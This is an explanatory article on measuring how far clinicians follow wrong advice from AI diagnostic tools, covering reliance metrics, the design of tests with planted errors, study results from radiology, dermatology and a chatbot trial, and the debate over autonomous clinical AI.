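For each case, the testers record whether each of three answers was right: the clinician's first answer, the tool's answer and the clinician's final answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, sets out all eight possible combinations. The four most informative are those in which only the clinician or only the tool starts out right. The names below come from *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025).

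| First answer | Tool | Final answer | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance |

The main measures are calculated from these counts. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines "relative AI reliance" by the wrong-to-right formula and "relative self-reliance" as 100% minus the right-to-wrong rate.

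| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Accuracy when the tool is right | Right final answers when the tool is right ÷ all cases where the tool is right |
| Accuracy when the tool is wrong | Right final answers when the tool is wrong ÷ all cases where the tool is wrong |
| Right-to-wrong switching | Over-reliance ÷ (over-reliance + correct self-reliance) |
| Wrong-to-right switching | Correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance) |
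| Commission error rate | Wrong recommendations the clinician follows ÷ all wrong recommendations |
| Omission error rate | Problems that both the tool and the clinician miss ÷ all problems the tool misses |

In the running example, suppose doctors only change their answers towards the tool's. When the tool omits the clot, 30 of their 80 right first answers become wrong, a right-to-wrong rate of 37.5%. When it lists the clot, 135 of their 180 wrong first answers become right, a wrong-to-right rate of 75%. The omission error rate is 50%.

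The tool didn't cause all of that 50%, because doctors working alone would have missed 20% of these patients. Real data need the same correction. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) tested 120 Australian medical students. The students missed 78% of dangerous prescriptions when the software failed to warn them and 49% when they had no warning software, so the faulty software accounted for about 29 percentage points.

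Clinicians sometimes correct a mistake, or abandon a right answer, simply because they looked again. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet, recorded five decisions in which the examiner went from wrong to right even though the AI was wrong. A group that takes a second look without the tool shows how often people change their answers anyway.

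### Why trust and agreement are poor substitutes

Asking staff whether they trust a tool, or counting how often they agree with it, is much easier than testing whether they follow its wrong advice. But an agreement rate doesn't show whether they accept the wrong outputs. Suppose two doctors each review 100 yes-or-no outputs, of which 90 are right, and each doctor agrees with 90. The first rejects the ten wrong outputs and makes no mistakes. The second rejects ten right outputs and accepts all ten wrong ones, making 20 mistakes.

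Another weakness of reported trust is that people don't reliably act on it. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, found that nurses and physicians trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, found that radiologists rated advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced their diagnoses just as much. In a non-clinical experiment, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), how much people said they relied on the AI explained only about 18% of the variation in how much they followed its advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of published studies, points out that people's behaviour may change even when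 their confidence stays the same.

Even a score for appropriate reliance can mislead if it combines cases where the AI is right with cases where it is wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), another non-clinical experiment, adding explanations raised the overall score by two to four points. But when the AI was wrong, people corrected it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. A hospital looking only at the overall score could wrongly conclude that explanations help people catch the tool's errors.

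### Setting up the test

The participants should be the people who will use the tool, including junior doctors and temporary staff. Taking them off the rota is expensive, which helps explain why 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used novices. Volunteers may be keener on AI than their colleagues, so it is better to invite whole shifts.

Testers need cases with a settled answer. Lyell and colleagues had hospital doctors and pharmacists help write theirs, so that each contained one clearly dangerous prescription and the rest were clearly safe. A hospital can also run the tool on last year's patient records and collect the mistakes it makes. These real mistakes are often better than invented ones, which can be too obvious or unfairly hard to spot.

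A written case can easily make the error too easy or too hard to catch. In the running example, the doctor's best safeguard is to ask the patient about recent operations. If the vignette mentions the knee replacement, the doctor doesn't have to ask, and if it leaves the operation out, the error is almost impossible to catch. An actor who plays the patient and mentions the operation only if asked would solve this, but each case would cost more. Multiple-choice answers create a similar problem, because seeing "pulmonary embolism" among the options reminds the doctor to consider it.

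Testers usually have the clinician answer alone, then show them the tool's output and let them revise. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, did this with radiographers and students reading X-rays of arms and hands. Only this method shows whether an individual changes their mind, but it can make a tool look safer than it is, because a doctor who has just written "possible clot" may be harder to mislead than one who sees the tool's list before meeting the patient. If clinicians will normally see the tool's output before forming their own view, testers should also include cases in that order and compare them with different cases that the same clinicians handle without the tool. Lyell and colleagues used this second approach, giving every student some scenarios with correct alerts, some with incorrect alerts and some with none.

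The test needs both wrong advice and missing advice, since a clinician who is good at rejecting a bad suggestion may be poor at noticing that advice is missing. In Lyell and colleagues' study, each faulty scenario showed a warning about a safe drug but none about the dangerous one.

Choosing how many errors to plant is harder. Suppose 30 doctors each see 20 cases and the tool is wrong in one case in 20, which may be realistic. That gives only 30 responses to an error. If doctors catch half, the margin of uncertainty is about 18 percentage points either way. Making the tool wrong in one case in four gives 150 responses and cuts the margin to about 8 points. (Both margins are a little optimistic, because one doctor's responses tend to resemble each other.)

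But doctors who see a tool fail in a quarter of cases may become suspicious and check more carefully than they would at work. In Choudhury and colleagues' experiment, 11 of the 21 recommendations were wrong, and participants learned the right answer after each one. Trust declined over the session in one set of cases but not in the other. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports that physicians in an earlier experiment, who had seen some wrong advice, rated the AI's correct advice lower than physicians who had seen only correct advice. These were different groups of people, so something else may explain the gap.

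One compromise is to begin with a run of correct outputs. Sánchez describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which the first ten suggestions were all correct, to build credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Testers can also analyse each clinician's first planted error separately, since the clinician had little reason to be suspicious before seeing it. However many errors are planted, the test's raw average is a poor guide to performance in daily use. The hospital should put the two separate accuracies into the formula above, along with the tool's real error rate.

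The briefing also affects the result. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classifying images of cells accepted fewer errors when told that the AI was 20% wrong than when told that it was 80% correct. Participants should therefore get the same introduction to the tool that staff will get. Testers should tell them afterwards which errors were deliberate.

A computer should randomise which clinicians see a wrong output for which case, and in what order. Otherwise the wrong outputs may fall on the harder cases. Choudhury and colleagues fixed in advance which recommendations would be wrong, so they couldn't separate the effect of a wrong recommendation from the effect of the case itself. Gaube and colleagues avoided this by randomly choosing which two of each physician's eight cases came with wrong advice.

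Graders should not know what the tool recommended, because they might be more lenient towards an answer they know it encouraged. *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), the registered plan for a trial in Lahore, specified that blinded reviewers would score each doctor's three leading diagnoses, the findings for and against them, and the next tests. This scoring can detect when a doctor reaches the right answer but has adopted some of the tool's bad reasoning.

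**Adding pressure.** Vignettes remove the pressure of waiting patients and the risk that a patient might die. It is hard to know which way this biases the result, because participants have more time to check the advice but less reason to. Rainey and colleagues' participants mostly used their own devices, including phones, and only about 3% had a diagnostic workstation. Testers can restore some realism with the hospital's own screens, a time limit and interruptions. Lyell and colleagues, for example, stopped students midway to calculate a drug dose. Testers who set a time limit also need a rule for counting unanswered cases. Choudhury and colleagues counted 50 missing responses as rejections, which raised the apparent rate of rejecting correct advice from 13% to 16%.

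### Choosing the comparison groups

A doctor who gives the same wrong answer as the tool may have followed it or made the same mistake independently. To tell these apart, testers can give the same cases to a second group of doctors who never see the tool's output. Suppose 50% of the doctors who see a wrong suggestion give it as their answer, but 30% of the second group give that answer too. The suggestion then accounts for only about 20 of the 50 percentage points, though without the second group, testers might have attributed all 50 to over-reliance.

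Bad advice can mislead a doctor whether it comes from software or a colleague. To isolate automation bias, testers can give two groups the same wrong advice and tell only one that it came from software. In a chest X-ray study, Gaube and colleagues told some physicians that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Wrong advice reduced accuracy by a similar amount in both groups, so the results don't suggest that physicians defer more to AI than to colleagues. If a hospital found the same, changing the timing of advice from any source would probably help more than warning staff about AI in particular. An AI tool could still do more damage than a colleague, because it comments on every patient rather than a few.

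Lack of training is another possible explanation. In the Lahore trial, all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. One group could consult ChatGPT with deliberate errors added to some of its suggestions, and the other could consult it without added errors. The group with the added errors scored lower, and missing the course can't explain the difference. But the trial couldn't show whether the course helped, because everyone took it. To find out, testers would have to train a random half of the participants before the test and the rest afterwards.

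The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so it could measure how much the added errors worsened doctors' performance, but not whether doctors using the flawed version did worse than they would have done alone. A hospital deciding whether to buy a tool needs the second comparison most.

### Moving to a small live trial

If the results are good enough, the next step is a small trial with real patients. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues worked with 151 experts from 18 countries to develop DECIDE-AI, a guideline for reporting such trials (*Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, 2022). It covers the stage when a tool's output first affects patients' care, after testing on stored data and before a large comparative trial.

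The checklist has 27 items, 17 of them specific to AI. Researchers should report:

- which version of the tool they used, and any changes they made during the study
- how they chose and trained the users, whom the guideline treats as study participants alongside the patients
- when in the workflow the output appeared, and who made the final decision
- how often users agreed with the tool, why they departed from it, and when it changed their minds
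- errors by the software or its users, and any harm to patients
- how easy the tool was to use, and how users' performance changed with practice

The checklist makes a comparison group optional, because trials this small can rarely prove that a tool works better than usual care. The experts left out users' trust because they knew of no accepted way to measure it. Vasey and colleagues say that following the checklist makes a study easier to judge but doesn't make it a good one. For instance, the item on agreement doesn't require researchers to separate cases where the tool was right from those where it was wrong, so a hospital should add that requirement.

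A small live trial can reveal problems that a simulation misses, such as a list that loads after the doctor has ordered the tests, but it will usually contain too few errors to replace the simulation. If the emergency department sees 100 patients with clots in six months and the assistant omits the clot in 10% of them, doctors will face about ten omissions. If they catch five, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%.

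## What the tests have found

Researchers measured how wrong computer advice affects clinicians well before the current AI tools existed. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) systematically reviewed 74 studies of automation bias in medicine and other fields. They reported that wrong advice from decision support raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. If doctors working alone would get 20 cases in 100 wrong, doctors given wrong advice would get about 25 wrong. Some of the early evidence came from real patients. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of automated ECG readings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, in which 10% of the cases ended in unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

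A newer meta-analysis, *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, pooled 23 studies of clinicians looking for cancer on scans. With AI, their average sensitivity rose from 66% to 79% and their specificity from 82% to 87%, though the overall gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. These averages could hide a drop in accuracy on the cases the AI got wrong.

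### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In the best-known experiment on wrong advice from AI, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale for describing breast images. The category helps determine what happens to the patient next. The radiologists saw suggested categories that they believed came from an AI system, but the system didn't exist. As mentioned earlier, the first ten suggestions were correct and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category and their average experience of reading mammograms. The experience figures come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

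| Group | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (5 months) | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (13 months) | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (about 11 years) | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Nobody in the experiment read the mammograms without suggestions, so the results can't show how much of the 60-point gap in the first row is harm done by the tool. A radiologist with five months' practice might have misclassified many of the 12 mammograms that came with wrong suggestions even without the tool. Right suggestions may also have raised accuracy on the others, so part of the gap could be a benefit.

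The error rate was also far higher than a hospital should accept. With the formula from the previous section, a tool that was wrong 30% of the time would leave the inexperienced group with an overall accuracy of about 62% and the very experienced group with 71%. If the tool were wrong only 5% of the time and the radiologists behaved the same way, the figures would be 77% and 80%. But they might behave differently, because people who rarely see a tool fail could check it even less.

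The inexperienced radiologists rated the supposed AI's accuracy at a median of nine out of ten and their own skill at two. Given those beliefs, it was sensible to defer. Their mistake was trusting this particular system too much, which the researchers had encouraged by making its first ten suggestions correct. A real tool that performed well in its first month could encourage the same excessive trust.

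The very experienced group was misled less often, but this finding rests on only 60 responses, from five radiologists who each read 12 misleading cases. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that Dratsch had expected wrong suggestions to sway the less experienced readers and was surprised that they also affected the most experienced.

### Cancers the software failed to mark

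In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, to read 60 cases unaided while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later, the readers read the same cases with commercial software that marks suspicious regions and scores them out of 100.

The researchers had chosen 14 cancers that the software missed. The readers' median sensitivity on these fell from 71% without the software to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers to five or six. These were omission errors by experienced readers who had found most of the tumours on their own six weeks earlier.

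On 14 normal cases that the software wrongly flagged, the readers did better with the software than without it, and their median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these cases, where the software marked three regions, scoring them 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it when working alone, but only two did with the software.

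The low scores may have reassured the readers. Having the software may also have made them less willing to recall women in general, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. The cause is harder to identify because everyone read without AI first, so anything else that changed between the two rounds would look like an effect of the software.

Eye tracking showed that, on the missed cancers, readers fixed their gaze on a spot 0.44 times a second with the software, compared with 0.47 without it. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that correct suggestions didn't change how they looked, which counts against general tiredness or boredom in the second round as the explanation. But a 6% drop in fixations seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half the cancers they had found. Some readers may have looked straight at a tumour and decided it was harmless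 because the software hadn't marked it.

Hall lists other limits, including that the test used only one company's software and that the readers had little practice with AI. The software had also missed a cancer in almost a quarter of the test cases, a much higher share than in real screening, where most women have no cancer.

If software misses one cancer in ten, and readers' sensitivity on those cancers falls by 32 points, overall sensitivity falls by 3.2 points. A gain of about 3.6 points on the other nine-tenths would offset this loss. A large Swedish trial suggests that gains of that size are realistic. Sánchez reports that among the trial's roughly 106,000 women, AI-supported screening found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading. A smaller eye-tracking experiment, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, also found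 better average accuracy with AI. Its 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer.

So AI-supported screening can find more cancers overall even if it makes readers worse at finding the ones it misses.

### An AI that was wrong almost half the time

Rainey and colleagues tested software on X-rays of arms and hands. It had done well on the laboratory images its developers used, but it was right about only 12 of 21 examinations from an Australian hospital. The researchers deliberately used this software to see how 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers would cope with a poor tool.

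The participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, or by 9.6 points among students. Although the AI was right only slightly more often than it was wrong, the participants' accuracy improved a little overall. They seem to have recognised some of the AI's errors.

The result is encouraging, but the format made it easier to resist the AI's mistakes. Participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and they saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced it. A heatmap centred on healthy bone is a visible sign that the AI may be wrong. Each person also saw only three examinations, too few for trust in the AI to build up as it might over months of use.

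### Flawed suggestions from a chatbot

A chatbot's suggestion is harder to check than a mark on a scan, because the chatbot can give plausible reasons for a plausible but wrong diagnosis. A trial in Lahore tested whether doctors with training in AI would catch such errors. Qazi and colleagues first posted the results as a preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, and then published them in *NEJM AI* in 2026.

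In one test, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six patient vignettes. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in ChatGPT's suggestions for three of the vignettes. The suggestions were optional, but about 70% of the participants used them, according to NEJM Clinician.

Physicians given the unaltered suggestions scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given the flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7), and even the low end of that range is a substantial loss. The first group's leading diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the second group.

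The 14-point loss is an average over all six vignettes, only three of which had planted errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the loss on those with errors was about 28 points. But the errors could also have lowered scores on the error-free vignettes, for example by making doctors doubt good suggestions after noticing a bad one.

The trial used GPT-4o, which newer models have long since overtaken, but the result doesn't depend on how good the model was because the researchers planted the errors. A better model would give doctors fewer wrong suggestions, but the trial doesn't show whether doctors would catch a larger or smaller share of them.

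The course didn't fully protect these doctors, but because they all took it, the trial can't show whether it helped. If untrained doctors would have lost 25 points, the course prevented almost half of the damage. If they would also have lost 14, it made no difference. If they would have lost only 8, perhaps because they seldom consulted ChatGPT, it made things worse. This last possibility is plausible, because the course taught doctors how to write good prompts as well as how to criticise the answers, and may have encouraged them to use the tool more.

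A certificate of AI training is no evidence that a doctor will catch a tool's errors, so a hospital has to test that separately. The same group has since run a trial of behavioural nudges, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026).

### Whether doctors learn from what happens to patients

In all of these experiments, participants had to judge each suggestion with little or no information about how earlier patients had fared. Doctors in practice might learn that a tool is unreliable by seeing their patients' results. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this possibility in two experiments with a total of 223 physicians.

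The physicians treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels had no predictive value; in the first experiment, 70% of patients with either label recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

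The 105 physicians in that experiment gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated how well it worked on a scale from 0 to 100, giving it 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the ratings should have been the same.

The table helps show why this is hard to notice. It gives what a typical physician would have seen, calculated from the average treatment rates and rounded to whole patients.

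| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Given the drug | 27 | 17 |
| Recovered with the drug | 19 | 12 |
| Not given the drug | 3 | 13 |
| Recovered without the drug | 1 | 3 |
| Total recoveries | 20 | 15 |

The "highly sensitive" patients did recover more often, because physicians acting on that label gave more of them a drug that worked. A physician who compared total recoveries in each group would conclude that the AI was right. To see the mistake, she would have to keep count over 60 cases and compare only the treated patients, who recovered at about the same rate in both groups (19 of 27 and 12 of 17, both about 70%).

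Vinas and colleagues set the correct rating at 50, the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug. Some physicians may instead have rated the drug by the share of treated patients who recovered, which would give 70, so the individual ratings are hard to judge. The difference between the two groups' ratings is better evidence because it should be zero under either interpretation.

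In the second experiment the drug had no effect. Physicians again relied on the labels and failed to realise that the drug was useless.

The physicians had no medical history, test results or mechanism to reason about, and they probably cared less than they would about real patients. But real practice is harder in other ways. Outcomes emerge weeks later, if at all, and often another doctor sees them. A hospital therefore shouldn't count on its staff to discover a bad risk score through experience. Someone has to compare outcomes across the whole group of patients, including some for whom clinicians went against the score.

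### Dermatologists who mostly kept their own answers

Doctors do not defer to AI in every experiment. For *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), Küper, Lodde and colleagues recruited 223 dermatologists. Each rated 24 skin lesions on a scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant, then saw an AI's rating and could revise their own. The researchers told them that the AI was 80% accurate and made its ratings wrong for five of the 24 lesions, chosen at random.

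The dermatologists were right 63% of the time alone and 65% with the AI. They would have been right 79% of the time if they had always accepted its answer. The table shows what happened when either their first answer or the AI's was right, but not both.

| First answer | AI | Final answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 139 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 1,245 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 487 |
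| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 82 |

For every case in which the AI led a dermatologist away from a right answer, there were 15 in which a dermatologist kept a wrong answer that the AI could have corrected. Warning this group about over-reliance would therefore address the less common error.

But the dermatologists weren't especially good at recognising bad advice. They abandoned a right answer in 14% of the cases where the AI contradicted it, and corrected a wrong one in only 10% of the cases where the AI could have helped. Their reluctance to change their answers, whatever the AI suggested, was mainly what protected them from its errors.

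The scoring makes the dermatologists look slightly more stubborn than they were. A rating between 41 and 60 counted as wrong whichever way it leaned, and a dermatologist could move towards the AI's answer without crossing a scoring cutoff. On average, they moved about a tenth of the way towards it.

Three differences may explain why the dermatologists behaved so differently from the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment. The dermatologists had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's. They knew that the AI was wrong about one time in five, whereas the radiologists had just watched theirs get ten cases in a row right. They also had an average of 15 years' experience, while most of the radiologists had little more than a year of reading mammograms. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which of these mattered most.

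In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, an AI acted as the first reader and a radiologist as the second. The radiologists missed 45 cancers in 1,760 readings. The AI had also missed 32 of these cancers. It had correctly marked the other 13, but the radiologists dismissed the marks.

### Whether "automation bias" is the right name

Researchers also disagree about what the Lahore trial measured. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) argue that it showed only the effect of inaccurate information, which would mislead doctors whatever its source. The trial could not rule this out, because both groups received suggestions from ChatGPT and only the accuracy of the suggestions differed. The doctors might have lost the same 14 points if the errors had appeared in a consultant's letter.

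The strongest evidence for this view is the chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues. Wrong advice did about equal harm whether physicians thought it came from an AI or a radiologist. Sánchez takes this to mean the problem is how clinicians use advice when they are uncertain.

Other results support the same conclusion, though less firmly. Before testing physicians, Vinas and colleagues ran the drug experiment on members of the public without attributing the labels to an AI, and those participants made the same mistake. In the double-reading study, second readers dismissed seven of the 13 correctly marked cancers when they knew that the first reader was an AI, and six when the researchers concealed this. That gives no sign that knowing about the AI mattered, but 13 cases are too few to settle much.

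Physicians who make the same error as an AI may not be following its advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a simulation in which an AI proposed diagnoses during every consultation, but only some physicians could see them. When the AI was wrong, physicians made the same error in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) if they saw its suggestion and in 19 of 47 (40%) if they couldn't. Some cases seem to have been misleading to both the physicians and the AI. The 17-point difference might come from seeing the suggestion, but it was small enough to be chance.

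A reasonable reply to Zwaan and colleagues is that the definition of automation bias doesn't require people to defer to machines more than to colleagues. A doctor who accepts a chatbot's diagnosis without rereading the vignette shows automation bias even if she would have treated a consultant's opinion the same way.

However, the definition of automation bias requires that a doctor neglected to check, and the Lahore scores can't establish that. A doctor could read the vignette twice, weigh ChatGPT's argument and still be convinced by a wrong suggestion. The objection therefore seems right on this narrower point. The trial shows that wrong suggestions harmed doctors' reasoning, and automation bias is one possible explanation.

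The name fits the missed breast cancers better. The software left those tumours unmarked but gave no false information about them, and readers who had found them unaided missed them when they used the software. A colleague's failure to mark them could have had the same effect. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment and telling half of the readers that the marks came from another radiologist.

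If confident wrong advice has the same effect whether it comes from an AI tool or a person, hospital staff need to get better at checking all advice against the patient in front of them. Those checks would also catch errors in referral letters and handovers.

The hospital should also compare the tool with the advice its doctors already get. Say the emergency department's junior doctors now phone a senior colleague about 1,000 patients a year, and the colleague's advice is wrong for 100 of them. An assistant that was wrong for 50 would mislead fewer doctors, provided that they followed bad advice from either source equally often. If the department blamed "automation bias" for the assistant's 50 errors and ignored the colleague's 100, it would reject the safer option.

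The software would still differ from senior colleagues, who make different mistakes from one another and so often catch each other's errors. If it overlooks operations recorded in scanned letters, it will overlook them for every doctor who uses it, including one asked for a second opinion.

### Experience, difficulty and time pressure

Experience gives some protection against wrong suggestions, as Dratsch and colleagues found. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a similar pattern among trainee radiologists, who judged breast images alongside an LLM's estimate of the risk of cancer. They chose the right next step in 84.0% of assessments when the estimate was accurate and in 67.3% when the researchers had made it wrong. Early-stage trainees accounted for the decline, while the performance of those near the end of their training remained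 stable.

A more dramatic result deserves less weight because it is based on very few decisions. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 21 clinicians children's records to assess for autism, some of them with software that suggested a diagnosis. When the software was wrong, trainees were right 0% of the time and fully trained clinicians 67%. The published percentages imply that the trainees' figure is based on four decisions and the trained clinicians' on six.

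Experience may protect less well against omissions. The NHS readers had a median of 14 years' practice, but they still missed far more cancers when the software hadn't marked them. No novices read the same cases, so we can't say whether they would have done worse. A Polish study of colonoscopy has raised the concern that skill may also fade if a tool does the task for long enough.

In the study by Küper and colleagues, more experienced dermatologists relied less on the AI both when it was wrong and when it was right. Dermatologists with up to five years' experience gained 0.7 points of accuracy from it and the rest gained 1.1, a difference that could be due to chance. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of software that looks for collapsed lungs, draws on other experiments to argue that junior doctors gain most from correct alerts and lose most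 from wrong ones. If so, keeping a tool away from juniors would deprive the people it could help most. In the pneumothorax study itself, emergency medicine specialists gained 42.6 points in subtle cases, so senior doctors can benefit too.

The evidence on difficulty is thinner and mixed. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt listed complex tasks among the conditions that affect automation bias, and it seems natural to rely on help when struggling. But in a study by Choudhury and colleagues, nurses and physicians trusted the AI's advice about half a point less, on a seven-point scale, when they found a case difficult. They may have reasoned that a hard case would be hard for the AI as well.

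Most beliefs about time pressure come from reviews and from research outside medicine. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes people as least likely to catch a system's errors when it has usually been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when they are near the end of a shift. It adds that people reportedly defer most to a machine's advice when it is that a case is normal, which is consistent with the missed breast cancers. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* also names fatigue and overload, and its typical examples come from aviation.

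Direct tests on clinicians are harder to interpret. Choudhury and colleagues imposed a 45-second limit on only one of their two sets of vignettes, so any difference between the sets could come from the cases themselves. The Lahore doctors had an average of 12.5 minutes per vignette and still lost 14 points, so a shortage of time is not the only cause.

A tool can also take up time its users need for checking. AuntMinnie reports that in the eye-tracking study, readers spent a median of 25 seconds on a mammogram with no marks and 34 seconds on one with four or more. A reader with a long list has to make up the extra time, and the obvious way is to spend less on the mammograms with no marks.

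## Choosing who should make each decision

A hospital that has tested a tool can leave a decision to the clinician alone, have the clinician make it with the tool, or let the tool's output take effect without review. The second option isn't necessarily the safest, though many people assume it is because the clinician and the tool can catch each other's mistakes. In a study by Küper and colleagues, dermatologists were right 65% of the time with an AI that was right 79% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting every answer it gave.

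### The case for AI alone

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues make a general argument for removing the clinician from some decisions. They argue that LLMs already rival or outperform doctors at five cognitive tasks: getting relevant information from the patient, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They also argue that the gap will probably widen as models improve and doctors lose skills by relying on them.

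They also argue that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone at a task, adding a doctor to catch its errors is likely to make the results worse. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some medical workflows, and perhaps many, by 2030.

The table gives some of the results they rely on. Three articles from 2026 summarise these results: Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?*, epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* and Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030*. AMIE is a medical chatbot from Google, and o3 is an OpenAI model.

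| Task | Cases | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a medical history (AMIE) | 159 simulated consultations | 85% rated favourably | 50% |
| Prescribing appropriate treatment (AMIE) | 159 simulated consultations | 90% | 37% |
| Ranking the correct diagnosis first (o3) | 377 complex cases | 60% | 15.9%, on 302 cases |
| Recommending the best treatment (Cedars-Sinai's system) | 461 real patients | 77.1% | 67.1% |
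| Reaching the right insulin dose (a voice assistant) | Randomised trial in type 2 diabetes | Median of 15 days | More than 56 days |

The insulin trial is the most persuasive of these because it randomised real patients and measured what happened to them. But adjusting one drug towards a measured target is a much narrower task than working out why someone is breathless. Other comparisons put the doctors at a disadvantage. A Microsoft system tested on 56 difficult cases reached the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians who had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

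Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* criticises what appears to be the Cedars-Sinai study. The patients were using virtual urgent care for simple complaints, mostly respiratory or urinary. The AI made no recommendation in 21% of cases because its confidence was too low, and the doctors who judged the recommendations were not blinded.

Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations. They also set aside a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. This is fairly defensible, since newer models will probably do at least as well as older ones. Studies in which an older model beat doctors therefore still count, even if those in which it failed to may not. The same reasoning doesn't extend to the claim about doctors working with AI, because their results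 depend as much on how doctors behave as on how good the model is.

Two of the four authors have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, an essay Vinod Khosla co-wrote, makes the more modest request that medicine be willing to experiment with putting AI in control. Readers can support that without believing the forecast for 2030.

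### The replies

In *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Axios, 2026), John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, said physicians have to stay in the loop and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in an emergency room. Many people wouldn't, which is a good reason to offer them a doctor, but their preference doesn't show whether a doctor or an LLM would treat them better.

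Whyte also doubts that performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine, which is a stronger objection. According to Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, a framework that the AMA released that month makes doctors responsible for balancing competing risks and fitting each decision to the patient's circumstances, preferences and goals. Emanuel and colleagues' list of five tasks leaves most of that out. But it doesn't follow that a doctor must also check every diagnosis or dose. A hospital could let software estimate the chance of a clot and leave the choice of treatment to the doctor and patient.

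The American College of Physicians has long held that AI should support physicians' decisions rather than replace them. That position predates the *JAMA* article and doesn't address its main claim, that a doctor's involvement could lower accuracy.

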